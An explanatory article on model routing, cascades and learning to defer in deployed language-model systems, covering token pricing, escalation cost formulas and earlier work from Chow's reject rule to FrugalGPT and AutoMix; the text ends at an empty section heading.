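# Model routing, cascades and small specialist models in deployed AI systems

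## What it means to route requests between models

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes text in reply. Developers sell access to such models by the call, and many products that look to their users like one assistant draw on several models. A support chat, for example, may use a small, cheap model for most questions and a large, expensive one for the rest. Model routing is the practice of choosing which model answers each request. A router makes this choice by reading the request before any model has answered it. The models it can choose from form the model pool. Routing is usually meant to save resources. Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues argue in *Doing More with Less* that a general-purpose flagship model can waste money, energy and computation on simple queries that a smaller model would handle.

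### What a call costs

Providers bill by the token, a fragment of text. By the estimate in Anthropic's *Pricing*, the price page of the company that makes the Claude models, a token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. Input tokens cover everything the model reads, including instructions, attached documents and the earlier conversation. Output tokens cover everything it writes. Each kind has its own price, which providers quote per million tokens:

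cost of a call = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

These were Anthropic's list prices in late 2026, with the uses that the company suggests:

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | the hardest technical work |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | long-running coding and knowledge work |
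| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | well-scoped tasks |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | high-volume classification, extraction, routing |

The Haiku price applies to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Longer prompts are charged at five times that price, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*. OpenAI has a similar range of prices, from $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra down to $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna.

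A letter of complaint and the company's instructions to the model might total 1,500 words (2,000 tokens), and the reply 300 words (400 tokens). At $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the input and the reply cost 1.6 cents each, or 3.2 cents in all. At $0.10 and $0.50, the same exchange costs 0.04 cents, one eightieth as much. The difference is negligible for one letter, but ten million letters a year would cost $320,000 at the higher prices and $4,000 at the lower ones.

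The choice of model affects latency, the wait between a request and its answer, as well as price. Latency matters in a live chat but hardly at all in an overnight job, and providers charge more for faster answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price, while OpenAI takes 30% off for customers who can wait up to two hours and 40% off for those who can wait eight. Smaller models are usually quicker as well as cheaper. Anthropic's *Models overview* rates its four model sizes from "slower" for the largest to "fastest" for the smallest.

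Reasoning models make costs harder to compare. They write out intermediate steps before the answer, often out of the customer's sight, and the provider bills those steps as output. Across the reasoning runs in *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), this hidden text accounted for a median 94.7% of the cost. Its length varies from call to call, so list prices are a poor guide to what a finished task will cost. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, gave several models the 30 problems of a 2026 American school mathematics contest. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 2.3 cents a call and solved 28. Claude Fable 5 averaged 21.6 cents and solved all 30, but half of its calls cost under about 10.5 cents and the most expensive cost almost $2. The two-problem difference is too small to rank the models on accuracy. Moon also cites earlier work in which the model with the lower list price actually cost more in roughly one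 of every three comparisons.

Costs break down differently for agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task. Most of what an agent's model reads is text it has read before, which providers store and charge for at a steep discount. In the low-effort coding runs of *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), this cached input made up 90% of the tokens and 27% of the spend, while output made up under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the spend. The cost of an agent's task can also vary widely between models. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports $8.46 per data-analysis task for GPT-6 Astra, about 150 times the 5.5 cents for a model from the Chinese GLM family.

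### Why one family comes in several sizes

A larger model needs more computation for every token, and many paid tasks, such as sorting millions of emails, do not need one. A developer that sold only its largest model would lose the customers who have such tasks. Developers therefore sell families of models, with each model in a cost tier, meaning a level of price and general ability.

Model tiers differ mainly in how hard a problem they can reliably handle, not in which subjects they cover. According to Anthropic's *Claude models explained*, the company trains every Claude model for coding, agentic tasks and knowledge work, and would not recommend one size for finance and another for science.

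A specialist model is trained for one task or domain, is usually small, and is not expected to do well elsewhere. OpenAI's live transcription model, which turns speech into text for about 1.7 cents a minute, roughly fits this description. A model named for a subject may not. OpenAI also sells models for cybersecurity, the life sciences and law, but GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 and $100 per million tokens, well above the flagship, and the newest legal model is a "configuration" of GPT-6.2 Astra sold at the same price as Astra.

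Starting with a cheap model may not be the best choice for a buyer. Anthropic advises customers to begin with the most intelligent model on general sale and reduce how long it thinks, because a capable model often finishes in fewer turns and so costs less per task. The company's overview page, however, suggests Opus 5.5, one tier lower, for most workloads. Advice from a seller to start with the expensive product calls for some caution, but the reasoning is plausible. If it holds for a given workload, a router that lowers the price per token may not lower the cost of the task.

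### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a customer of a software company types into its support chat that her card was charged twice in November.

A company's application usually sends its requests to a gateway, a server between applications and model providers, instead of directly to a model. In the commercial gateway that ngrok's *How It Works* describes, the server checks the application's access key, applies the customer's settings, selects a model, forwards the request with the provider's credentials, and then returns the response. According to Cloudflare's *Features*, its gateway can also answer a repeated request with a stored response, without running a model, and block requests once a team has used up its budget. It also logs requests and responses.

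The message may next go to a safety classifier, a separate model that labels requests or answers as risky and can block or redirect them. The billing question passes, and the router then classifies it as easy and picks a small model. If the conversation continues, the gateway must keep using that model to get the discount for cached text. Cloudflare's automatic router is designed to stay with the same model during a conversation.

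The model now writes an answer or declines. It should refuse harmful requests, and wrongly refusing a harmless one is usually called over-refusal. A refusal comes from the model itself, whereas a classifier can stop a request that the model would have answered. A second safety check may screen the text before it reaches the customer, and some systems also judge whether it is good enough to send.

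The order of these steps varies, and more than one company can be involved. Suppose the customer had asked how a piece of malware works, and the router had picked Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic runs its own safeguards on that model. It says that in most Claude applications, queries flagged by the cybersecurity safeguards go to Opus 4.8 instead, and those flagged by the biology safeguards go to Opus 5. Developers who use the API have to configure this themselves. The model that takes over is called the fallback model, a term that also covers a substitute for an overloaded model. Because the model that answers can differ from the one the router chose, Moon records the requested and served models separately.

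### Four decisions with similar names

Routing, in the strict sense, means choosing which model should answer a query. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) defines it as a single decision that maps a query to one model in the pool. ChatGPT, for example, has used a router to choose between a quick model and a reasoning one. A router may be a rule about the length of the message or a trained classifier. Either way, it has to predict from the query alone how well each model would do.

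In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and the system calls a stronger one only if that answer looks inadequate, a step called escalation. A cascade has better evidence than a router because it can inspect an actual answer, but it incurs the cost of that answer even when it discards it. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) identifies another tradeoff: a one-step router can choose any model from a broad pool but cannot revise its choice, while a conventional cascade can switch models but only in a fixed order. Varangot-Reille and colleagues found that most current methods choose a model before any answer is generated, which generally uses fewer resources. Production systems often combine this initial choice with escalation.

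Thinking effort is a setting for how much reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels, from low to max, and the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, are the same at every level. Turning effort down can save as much as changing models, so effort settings and routing can overlap in practice. For example, Moslem and Kelleher describe a router for the open-source vLLM software that uses a small classifier to decide whether each request gets step-by-step reasoning.

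*Which part of the network should process this token?* Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, and its vocabulary invites confusion, since it too has a "router" and "experts". Both are parts of one model. In certain layers the network holds a set of parallel blocks, typically between 8 and 128. As Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, set out the mechanism, a small learned component gives every block *i* a score for the token *x* at hand, converts the scores into weights *gᵢ(x)* that add up to one, and keeps only the few blocks with the highest weights. The layer's output is the weighted sum of what those blocks *Eᵢ* compute:

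y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen blocks

The choice happens at every such layer for every token, so one sentence involves hundreds of choices or more. Its purpose is also to save computation, since a model of this kind may use only 2 to 15% of its parameters on a given token.

Lasy and colleagues found that the blocks called "experts" lean somewhat towards particular themes, but that each serves many unrelated purposes. For each block, they took the 20 internal features that best predicted when the network would select it, and sorted the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. A block devoted to one subject, such as medicine or law, should draw its features from one cluster. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the average was 11.3 clusters, against about 16.6 for features picked at random. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports more specialization, with some blocks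 doing narrow jobs such as closing the brackets in typesetting code, and some in the middle and later layers coming close to being subject experts. The dispute matters little for routing between models, because on either account a block cannot answer a request on its own and customers cannot buy one.

### A bill for a thousand requests

Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests. A router sends 700 of them to a small model that costs 1 cent per request and the other 300 to a large model that costs 10 cents. The company pays 700 × $0.01 = $7 for the small model and 300 × $0.10 = $30 for the large one, or $37 in total. Sending every request to the large model would cost $100, so routing saves 63%.

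A cascade that escalated the same 300 requests would cost slightly more. The small model would answer all 1,000 for $10, and the large one would answer 300 of them again for $30, for a total of $40 plus the cost of checking the answers. Those 300 customers would also wait for both models, one after the other.

This calculation leaves out quality. A router that sent 70% of requests to the small model at random, and the rest to the large one, would have the same expected bill of $37. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the small model would get 800 of the 1,000 requests right and the large one 950. The random router would then be expected to get 0.7 × 800 + 0.3 × 950 = 845 right. A router that sent all 200 of the small model's failures to the large model would get at least 950 right, while one that kept all 200 on the small model might get as few as 750. The bill is the same in each case,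 so a reported saving means little without a measure of answer quality.

How much this matters depends on what a mistake costs. Compared with using the large model alone, the coin-tossing router saves $63 but gives 105 fewer right answers, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer costs less than 60 cents. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) extends this comparison by assigning dollar costs to both errors and waiting. On difficult mathematics questions, the reasoning models of the time were more economical once a mistake cost more than 20 cents, assuming waiting was free. With waiting priced at up to $5 a minute, that threshold rose to about $10. Sending a refund to the wrong customer costs more than 20 cents, though a clumsy sentence in a summary probably doesn't.

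The calculation shows why companies mix models. It is less clear whether this mixing is evidence that AI is developing as an ecosystem of specialised services, as the researcher K. Eric Drexler proposed, or that companies are mostly buying the same general ability in several sizes. Mixing also raises a safety question, because it is unclear what anyone can promise about how the whole system will behave if the models behind one product refuse different requests and the user cannot tell which model will answer.

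## From reject options to learning to defer: the earlier history

The coin-tossing router in the billing example did badly because it had no way to predict which requests the small model would get wrong. Engineers were working on forms of that problem about sixty years before companies began selling access to language models. Their solutions depend on exact conditions, only some of which language models meet.

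### Declining to answer

Early character-reading machines had to cope with worn type and noisy sensors, and a machine that named a letter every time would sometimes name the wrong one. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated this as a matter of costs. Let a correct answer cost nothing, a wrong one cost 1, and a rejection, which hands the character to a clerk, cost *c*. If the machine's most probable reading has probability *p*, then:

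expected cost of answering = 1 − p
cost of rejecting = c

The machine should therefore reject whenever 1 − *p* > *c*, which is Chow's rule. If a clerk costs 1 cent per character and a misreading costs 5 cents, *c* is 0.2. A character that is 70% likely to be a "1" and 30% likely to be a "7" has an expected cost of 0.3, so it should go to the clerk. At 88% the expected cost falls to 0.12 and the machine should answer. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, 96% would lead to the same decision as 88%. The decision depends only on whether the probability is below 80%.

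In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow also derived a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. If the rule is relaxed slightly, from c = 0.20 to c = 0.21, each newly accepted character has a 20 to 21% chance of being wrong, so about 20 of every 100 will be errors. Adding up the errors from such steps gives the total error rate without checking the answers.

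Chow's rule depends on knowing the true class probabilities, which *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes are usually unknown in real problems. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. The paper proposed a separate threshold for each class, so that if a digit classifier is overconfident about sevens, for example, the threshold for sevens can be raised.

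A model's prediction can be unreliable because the input is ambiguous or because it is unlike anything in the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys methods for both cases and sorts them by when they decide whether to reject an input. A separate rejector screens the input before the predictor runs. This avoids running the predictor on rejected inputs, but the rejector cannot learn from the predictor's mistakes, and engineers typically use it only to catch unfamiliar inputs. A dependent rejector examines the prediction first and can catch ambiguous inputs too. Routers resemble separate rejectors and cascades resemble dependent ones, although a modern router can learn from records of which requests each model got right, so it can do more than detect unfamiliar inputs.

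Chow's rule does not transfer directly to free text, because a language model assigns probabilities to the next token, not to the correctness of a whole answer. If it gave every token of a 400-token reply a probability of 0.99, the reply would have a probability of 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. Much of the remaining probability belongs to other wordings, many of them just as good. A threshold of 80% would therefore reject almost every reply of that length, so a cascade needs some other estimate of whether an answer is good enough. It can then weigh that estimate against the cost of escalating, as in Chow's rule.

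### Choosing an algorithm for each problem

Chow's machine had one alternative to answering. Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, took up the general case, in which several algorithms can solve a problem and none is best on every instance. The work began as a 77-page technical report at Purdue University and came out in a journal in 1976. COSEAL's *Algorithm Selection*, a page from a research group in this area, gives the modern form. Let *m(i, a)* measure how well algorithm *a* does on problem *i*. The task is to find a rule *s* that picks an algorithm for each problem and makes the average result as good as possible:

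choose s to maximise the average of m(i, s(i)) over the problems that turn up

With requests in place of problems and models in place of algorithms, this is a definition of routing. Price can go into the measure. Let a right answer be worth 60 cents, and take the earlier prices of 1 cent for the small model and 10 cents for the large one. The large model is the better choice when

60 × p(large is right) − 10 > 60 × p(small is right) − 1

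that is, when it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 15 percentage points. If a right answer is worth $5, an improvement of 2 points is enough. The same comparison works for any number of models at any prices, which Chow's rule does not cover.

A rule that ignores the request and always picks the same algorithm also counts as an *s*. The best of these rules always picks the best fixed model, and it is the baseline a router has to beat. The upper bound is the oracle, an imaginary router that always picks a model that answers the request correctly.

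Rice's formulation does not specify *m*, and supplying it is the hard part. For a sorting program, *m* can be the running time, which is easy to measure, but for a letter to an angry customer, someone has to judge the quality, and two judges may disagree. The average of *m* also depends on which requests arrive, so a router tuned on last year's billing questions may do poorly after a product launch. When a provider replaces a model, the old measurements of *m* no longer describe the model pool.

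### Stages in series

The best-known early cascade detected faces in photographs. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, slid a small window across each image at many sizes and classified every window as face or not. Their test set of 130 images had only 507 faces in about 75 million windows, so using the same amount of computation on each window would have been very wasteful.

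Viola and Jones's face detector tests each window of an image in stages. A stage adds up evidence from simple features, such as whether the band across the eyes is darker than the cheeks below it. The detector discards any window that fails a stage and passes the rest to a larger, slower stage. The usual training procedure sets a stage's threshold to keep total errors low. Viola and Jones lowered the threshold so that nearly every face would pass, and accepted many false alarms, because later stages could remove false alarms but could not recover a discarded face.

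Let *dᵢ* be the share of faces that stage *i* passes and *fᵢ* the share of non-faces that it wrongly passes, each measured only on the windows that reach that stage. The rates for the whole cascade are products:

overall detection rate = d₁ × d₂ × … × dₖ
overall false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ

Ten stages that each pass 99% of faces and 30% of non-faces together give a detection rate of 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and a false-positive rate of 0.30¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. The small losses of faces also compound, so each stage would have to pass 99.9% of faces for all ten to keep 99%. Later stages are harder to build because the non-faces that reach them are the ones that earlier stages wrongly passed. Viola and Jones trained each new stage on those mistakes.

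Their detector had 38 stages and 6,061 features, with 1, 10, 25, 25 and 50 features in the first five stages. The average window needed only 10 features. As a rough check, if each stage passed 40% of its windows, the first five would use 1 + 4 + 4 + 1.6 + 1.3, or about 12 features per window. On a 700 MHz Pentium III, the detector processed an image in 0.067 seconds, about 15 times as fast as an earlier system by Rowley and colleagues, who had also used a quick network to screen images for a slower one. The cascade was not clearly more accurate than the older system. With 167 false detections across the test set, it found 93.9% of the faces against 90.1% for the older system, but with only 10 false detections allowed, it found 76.1% against 83.2%.

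The multiplication applies to language models whenever a request has to pass several checks. In a cascade of language models, accepting a bad answer from the cheap model is the irreversible error, because the request then never reaches the stronger model. The face detector's savings are harder to repeat. It evaluated under 0.2% of its features on the average window because faces are so rare. In the earlier billing example, 30% of requests needed the large model, and the cascade still cost 40% of what the large model alone would have cost.

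Training data is another difference. Any detection in a photograph without a face is a mistake, so Viola and Jones could collect as many hard examples as they liked by running the unfinished detector over such photographs. There is no equally easy way to detect that a summary left out the main point.

### Deferring to an expert who may be wrong

Chow's fixed cost *c* implies that whoever takes over is equally reliable on every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) dropped this assumption in *Predict Responsibly* and named the resulting problem learning to defer. They give the example of a model that does badly on melanomas without pigment. If deferral depended only on the model's confidence, these cases would go to a doctor, but the model should answer them itself if the doctor is even worse at recognising them. They proved that learning to reject is the special case of learning to defer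 in which the decision-maker has the same loss on every example. They mention that the decision-maker could be a proprietary black-box model instead of a person, which is the situation of a company that escalates to a large model through a paid API.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote down one loss for the whole system. A classifier *h* gives an answer *h(x)*, and a rejector *r* decides whether to use it (*r* = 0) or to ask the expert (*r* = 1). The expert's answer is *m* and the truth is *y*. Writing 1{…} for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, the loss is:

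L(h, r) = average of [ 1{h(x) ≠ y} × 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} × 1{r(x) = 1} ]

It counts the classifier's mistakes where the classifier answers and the expert's mistakes where the expert does. The second term can also include a penalty for consulting the expert. Without that penalty, the best rule is to defer when the expert's chance of being right on the input is at least as high as the probability of the classifier's top label. Chow's rule with *c* = 0.2 rejects the 70% character above. The new rule defers it to a clerk who is right 90% of the time on such characters, but not to one who is right 60% of the time.

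If the classifier can learn everything, it can be trained on its own and compared with a separate estimate of the expert's reliability. A small model cannot learn everything, so which cases it learns matters. In an invented set of 1,000 cases, the expert gets all 600 of type A right but only half of the 400 of type B. The classifier can learn only one type, reaching 95% accuracy on it and 50% on the other. Trained alone, it learns type A, the more common type, and the system gets 600 + 200 = 800 right. Trained jointly, it learns type B, and the system gets 600 + 380 = 980 right. The classifier's overall accuracy falls from 77% to 68%, so anyone who tested only the classifier would choose the worse system.

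The joint loss is hard to minimise directly. It jumps when an answer changes from wrong to right and is flat everywhere else, which gives a training procedure no direction to move in. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, known as a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if, with unlimited data and a free choice of functions, minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the original loss. Mozannar and Sontag built theirs by treating "defer" as one more label. The network divides a total of 1 among all the labels, including this one. If *s(y)* is the share for the true label and *s(defer)* the share for deferring, the loss on one example is:

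−log s(y) − 1{m = y} × log s(defer)

The first term favours the true label, and the second favours deferring on examples that the expert gets right. When the loss is at its minimum, each ordinary label has a share equal to its probability divided by 1 + *e*, where *e* is the expert's chance of being right, and deferring has a share of *e* ÷ (1 + *e*). With a top label at 0.7 and an expert at 0.9, the shares are 0.37 and 0.47, so the system correctly defers. Inconsistency has practical effects. Mozannar and Sontag extended the earlier loss of Madras and colleagues to many classes and proved that the result was not consistent. In their test on small photographs, the system trained with it never deferred.

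Their own method, joint training, helped most when data was scarce. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew five of the ten classes, it reached 70.1% accuracy, against 62.3% for separate training. With the full training set, the average gain was about one percentage point. In another test, which simulated an average human annotator, joint training scored 96.3%, separate training 95.1%, and the annotator alone 95.2%. But the jointly trained system sent about 48% of the images to the annotator, compared with about 21% for the separately trained system. The training loss did not include the cost of consulting the annotator, so the accuracy figures overstate the advantage of joint training for anyone who has to pay for annotation.

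The theory also has a gap, because consistency assumes that the models can be any functions, whereas the case for joint training concerns models too small to learn everything. In an experiment with linear classifiers, the consistent surrogate did no better than separate training. A variant that ignores the true label wherever the expert is right gained 6.4 points. The missing guarantee, described in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), is that if a limited class of functions contains a pair that makes no errors, minimising the surrogate over that class should find a pair that does about as well. Neither the 2020 loss nor its later extensions to several experts has this guarantee.

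Combining a classifier and an expert can also produce a bias larger than either has alone. Mozannar and Sontag tested systems that flag offensive tweets and measured how much more often they wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for the simulated expert. With separately trained deferral between the two, the combined gap was 0.449. With a different expert, whose own gap was 0.084, the combined gap was 0.151, and neither combined gap could have been predicted from the separate gaps alone.

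A company that routes between language models can use the optimal deferral rule, and it can learn the "expert's" strengths cheaply by running the large model on a sample of requests. It usually cannot use the full joint method, because it buys both models as they are and can train only the rejector. A developer that trains its own models could also train the small model to compensate for the large one's weaknesses. Both would still need a test for 1{m = y}, whether the large model's answer *m* matches the correct answer *y*, and open-ended requests rarely have a single correct answer. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites work that applies learning to defer to language models in extractive question answering, where the answer is a passage copied from a given text and so can still be checked.

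### Paying by the call

By 2020, companies were selling predictions by the API call, at quite different prices. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2020) found in *FrugalML* that recognising facial emotions in 10,000 images cost $15 at Google, $10 at Microsoft and $5 at Face++. The most expensive service was not always the most accurate, and the ranking changed with the data. Baidu was best at judging whether a text was positive or negative on two sets of Chinese reviews, while Google was best on two sets of English ones.

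FrugalML is a cascade with a budget. It first calls a base service, often a free open-source model, which returns a label and a confidence score. If the score is below a threshold, FrugalML pays for a second service and uses that answer instead. The threshold depends on the label, as in the proposal from 2000 for correcting Chow's rule, and so can the choice of second service. The method picks the base service, the thresholds and the second services together:

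maximise expected accuracy, subject to average cost per call ≤ budget

Chen and colleagues proved that an optimal strategy never needs more than two base services, however many are available, which makes the search manageable. On one set of face images, a free model handled 55% of them alone. FrugalML accepted "surprise" at a score of 0.86 but required 0.93 for "happy". A shared threshold of 0.86 would have accepted a wrong "happy" in one example, and raising it to 0.93 would have triggered an unnecessary paid call in another. With a budget of $5 per 10,000 images, the system was more accurate than the best single service, which cost $10. A majority vote among all the services cost $30 and was less accurate.

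Across 12 datasets, FrugalML matched the accuracy of the best commercial service for 24 to 90% less. Half of the results appear here, with costs per 10,000 calls:

| Task | Dataset | Best single service | FrugalML | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in faces | FER+ | $10 | $3.30 | 67% |
| Emotion in faces | EXPW | $10 | $5.00 | 50% |
| Sentiment, English | IMDB | $2.50 | $1.90 | 24% |
| Sentiment, Chinese | WAIMAI | $3.50 | $1.40 | 60% |
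| Speech | FLUENT | $41 | $26 | 37% |
| Speech | AUDIOMNIST | $41 | $3.90 | 90% |

These figures count the open-source model as free, although running it costs something. Chen and colleagues attribute the 90% saving to a base service whose confidence closely tracked its accuracy, and suspect that the savings on English sentiment were small because the confidence score was unreliable. If they are right, savings depend as much on how well the cheap model's confidence predicts its mistakes as on the price difference, and the same is true of a cascade of language models.

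The thresholds are harder to transfer because FrugalML learns one for each service and label, and free text has no list of labels. About 3,000 labelled examples were enough for tasks with at most 31 labels. A budget is also harder to keep, because the services FrugalML used charged a fixed fee per call, while language model fees vary. Chen and colleagues left tasks such as translation to future work. In 2023 they extended the approach to language models with FrugalGPT, a cascade that uses a trained scorer to judge each answer. Other groups later built the routers Hybrid LLM and RouteLLM.

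## Cascades: answer cheaply first, then decide whether to escalate

A cascade of language models gives the cheapest model's answer a score, usually between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold, the user gets that answer. Otherwise, the request escalates to the next model, which answers it from scratch, and the system scores that answer too. The user gets the last model's answer whatever its score.

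In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) built such a cascade for three tasks. To score answers, they trained DistilBERT, a language model much smaller than any in the pool, to predict from a question and an answer whether the answer was right. One task was to classify the movement of the gold price from a financial headline. GPT-J, a small open model, answered first, and its answer stood if it scored above 0.96. Otherwise AI21's J1-L answered, and its answer stood if it scored above 0.37. The remaining headlines went to GPT-4. This cascade was 1.5% more accurate than GPT-4 alone, at a fifth of the cost.

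When Chen and colleagues set their cascade to match the accuracy of the best single model, it cost 98.3% less for classifying headlines, 73.3% less for spotting legal sentences that overrule earlier cases, and 59.2% less for answering questions about a passage. The 98.3% saving is the largest of the three and comes from a task with four possible answers, at March 2023 prices, when GPT-4 input cost 150 times as much as GPT-J input.

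### When a cascade saves money

Let *c₁* be the price of an answer from the small model, *c₂* the price of one from the large model, and *e* the escalation rate, meaning the share of requests that escalate. Every request pays for the small model, and a share *e* pays for the large one as well:

average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

Using the large model for everything costs *c₂*. The cascade is cheaper when c₁ + e × c₂ < c₂, which rearranges to:

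e < 1 − c₁ ÷ c₂

At the earlier prices of 1 cent for the small model and 10 cents for the large one, the cascade saves money as long as fewer than 90% of requests escalate. If the small model costs 4 cents, that limit falls to 60%, and a 30% escalation rate gives an average cost of 7 cents per request. If it costs 8 cents, the limit is 20%, and the same escalation rate gives an average of 11 cents, more than using the large model alone.

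Scoring also costs money, and *c₁* should include that cost. Suppose the score comes from asking the small model the same question 16 times. With an 80-fold price gap, like the one between Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, the limit falls from about 99% to 80%. With a 10-fold gap, the 16 answers cost more than the call they might avoid. An audit of 15 systems in *Adaptive Computation in the LLM Era* (2026) found that published savings are often not comparable, partly because researchers count checking calls and rejected samples inconsistently.

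The formula should use measured costs, not list prices. In the tests of *Switchcraft* (2026), a router for agents that use software tools, Qwen-3.5-9B had a lower list price than GPT-5-nano but cost 29% more per query, because it split the same text into about twice as many tokens and produced longer outputs.

Escalated requests may also take unusually large amounts of time and energy. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, timed cascades built from three pairs of small open models. With a quarter of requests escalated, the cascades took 27.5 to 58.2% less time than the larger model alone. With half escalated, they took only 0.9 to 32.3% less time, and one cascade used slightly more energy than the larger model alone. Hossen and colleagues point to input length, because a cascade that escalates mostly long inputs can take nearly as much time and energy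 as the larger model alone. *c₂* should therefore be averaged over the requests that escalate, not over all requests.

### How to score an answer

The score that takes the least computation is the probability that the small model assigned to its own tokens. Multiplying these probabilities penalises length, as it did for the 400-token reply that came out at 1.8%. Taking their geometric mean removes the penalty but can hide one improbable token. If a 100-token answer has 99 tokens at 0.99 and a wrong year at 0.05, the mean is still 0.96. *Language Model Cascades* (2024) reports that scores of this kind can give too much or too little weight to an answer because of its length. In its experiments with Google's FLAN-T5 models, a rule trained on the individual token probabilities did significantly better.

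Another option is to ask the small model whether its answer is right. *AutoMix* (Aggarwal, Madaan et al., 2023) does this for questions about a supplied text. The model reads the text, the question and its own answer, then labels the answer correct or incorrect. It repeats this several times with some randomness, and the share of "correct" labels is the score. In one example, the text dated the first cup of tea to about 2737 BC, but Llama 2 13B answered 1990. When asked to check, it rejected the answer because the text did not mention 1990. AutoMix is not designed for factual questions without a text, where the model could check its answer only against its own memory.

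These labels are noisy even when a text is available. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore added a component that learns, from as few as 50 labelled examples, how likely each of the two models is to answer correctly at a given score. On questions about research papers, it learned that very low scores from Mistral 7B tended to mark questions that no model could answer. It left those questions with the small model, whereas a plain threshold would have sent them to GPT-4, adding cost without producing a correct answer.

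The AutoMix paper measured accuracy gained per unit of extra spending and compared it with the gain from randomly mixing the two models. Across three small models and five datasets, AutoMix improved on random mixing by 8.5 to 157%. It beat both FrugalGPT and the router Hybrid LLM in 14 of the 15 combinations, and FrugalGPT did worse than random mixing in four. The large model cost 60 to 200 times as much as the small one in these tests, so self-checking cost almost nothing by comparison.

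Measuring agreement between repeated samples requires no supplied text. The system asks the small model the same question many times and uses the share of the most common answer as the score. A model that consistently makes the same error will therefore score perfectly. A program must also be able to compare the answers. Sixteen drafts of a letter will all differ, so the system would first have to group them by meaning.

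A trained scorer like FrugalGPT's can pick up signs of error that the small model's confidence doesn't reflect. Chen and colleagues caution that the scorer needs labelled training examples similar to the requests it will handle.

For some tasks the system can test the answer, for instance by running generated code. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, gave a cascade the tests from SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software issues. Even with this perfect check, an ordinary threshold cascade of ten models averaged 38.5% across a range of budgets, below the 40.5% for simply mixing models. A pass-or-fail test allows only two policies, accepting everything or accepting only what passes. Under the second, the system pays for all ten models on any issue that none of them can fix. A cascade that also estimated whether later models were likely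 to succeed averaged 53.2%. Outside a benchmark, someone has to write the tests, and a wrong fix may pass them.

### Confident mistakes

The wrong answers that a cascade accepts from its small model limit its accuracy. Suppose the cascade accepts the small model's answers to 700 of 1,000 requests, and 60 of those answers are wrong. Even if the large model gets the other 300 requests right, the cascade gets only 940 right. Raising the threshold for accepting answers helps if the wrong answers score lower than the right ones, but not if the small model is confidently wrong.

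Real large models make mistakes too, so the comparison with using the large model for everything has two parts:

cascade accuracy = large model's accuracy − share of requests accepted where only the large model is right + share accepted where only the small model is right

The last term is how FrugalGPT could beat GPT-4. On about 6% of the headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and GPT-J was right.

Hossen and colleagues measured how well a small model's confidence can be used to find the mistakes worth escalating. They paired a model of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with one of 3 to 4 billion from the same family (Qwen3, Gemma 3 or Llama 3.2) and collected 42,288 answers to multiple-choice questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. They measured confidence as the gap in probability between the small model's top two choices. They then escalated the half of the requests with the smallest gaps and compared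 the result with escalating a random half.

The detection score in this table is the chance that a mistake the larger model would fix has lower confidence than another request, both chosen at random. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Task | Dataset | Detection score, average | Accuracy gain over random escalation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classification | SIB-200 | 0.705 | 2.5 to 5.6 |
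| Reading comprehension | Belebele | 0.612 | 1.4 to 4.7 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | MMLU-ProX-Lite | 0.510 | −1.0 to 1.1 |

On the knowledge and reasoning questions, 63 to 86% of the small models' most confident fifth of answers were wrong. A cascade that accepted only that fifth and sent everything else to a flawless model would still reach no more than 83 to 87% accuracy. The actual larger models would have fixed only 16 to 22% of those confident mistakes. Escalating half the requests based on confidence gave 20 to 25% accuracy, while an oracle choosing which half to escalate would have reached 33 to 36%, so confidence missed mistakes that the larger models could have fixed.

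These are very small models by late-2026 standards, and they answered only 15 to 21% of the knowledge and reasoning questions correctly. Larger models' confidence may be more informative. But as in learning to defer, the decision to escalate should depend on how much better the larger model in the cascade would do. Moslem and Kelleher describe a translation router, RouteLMT, that predicts this improvement directly.

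### Routing and cascading as one problem

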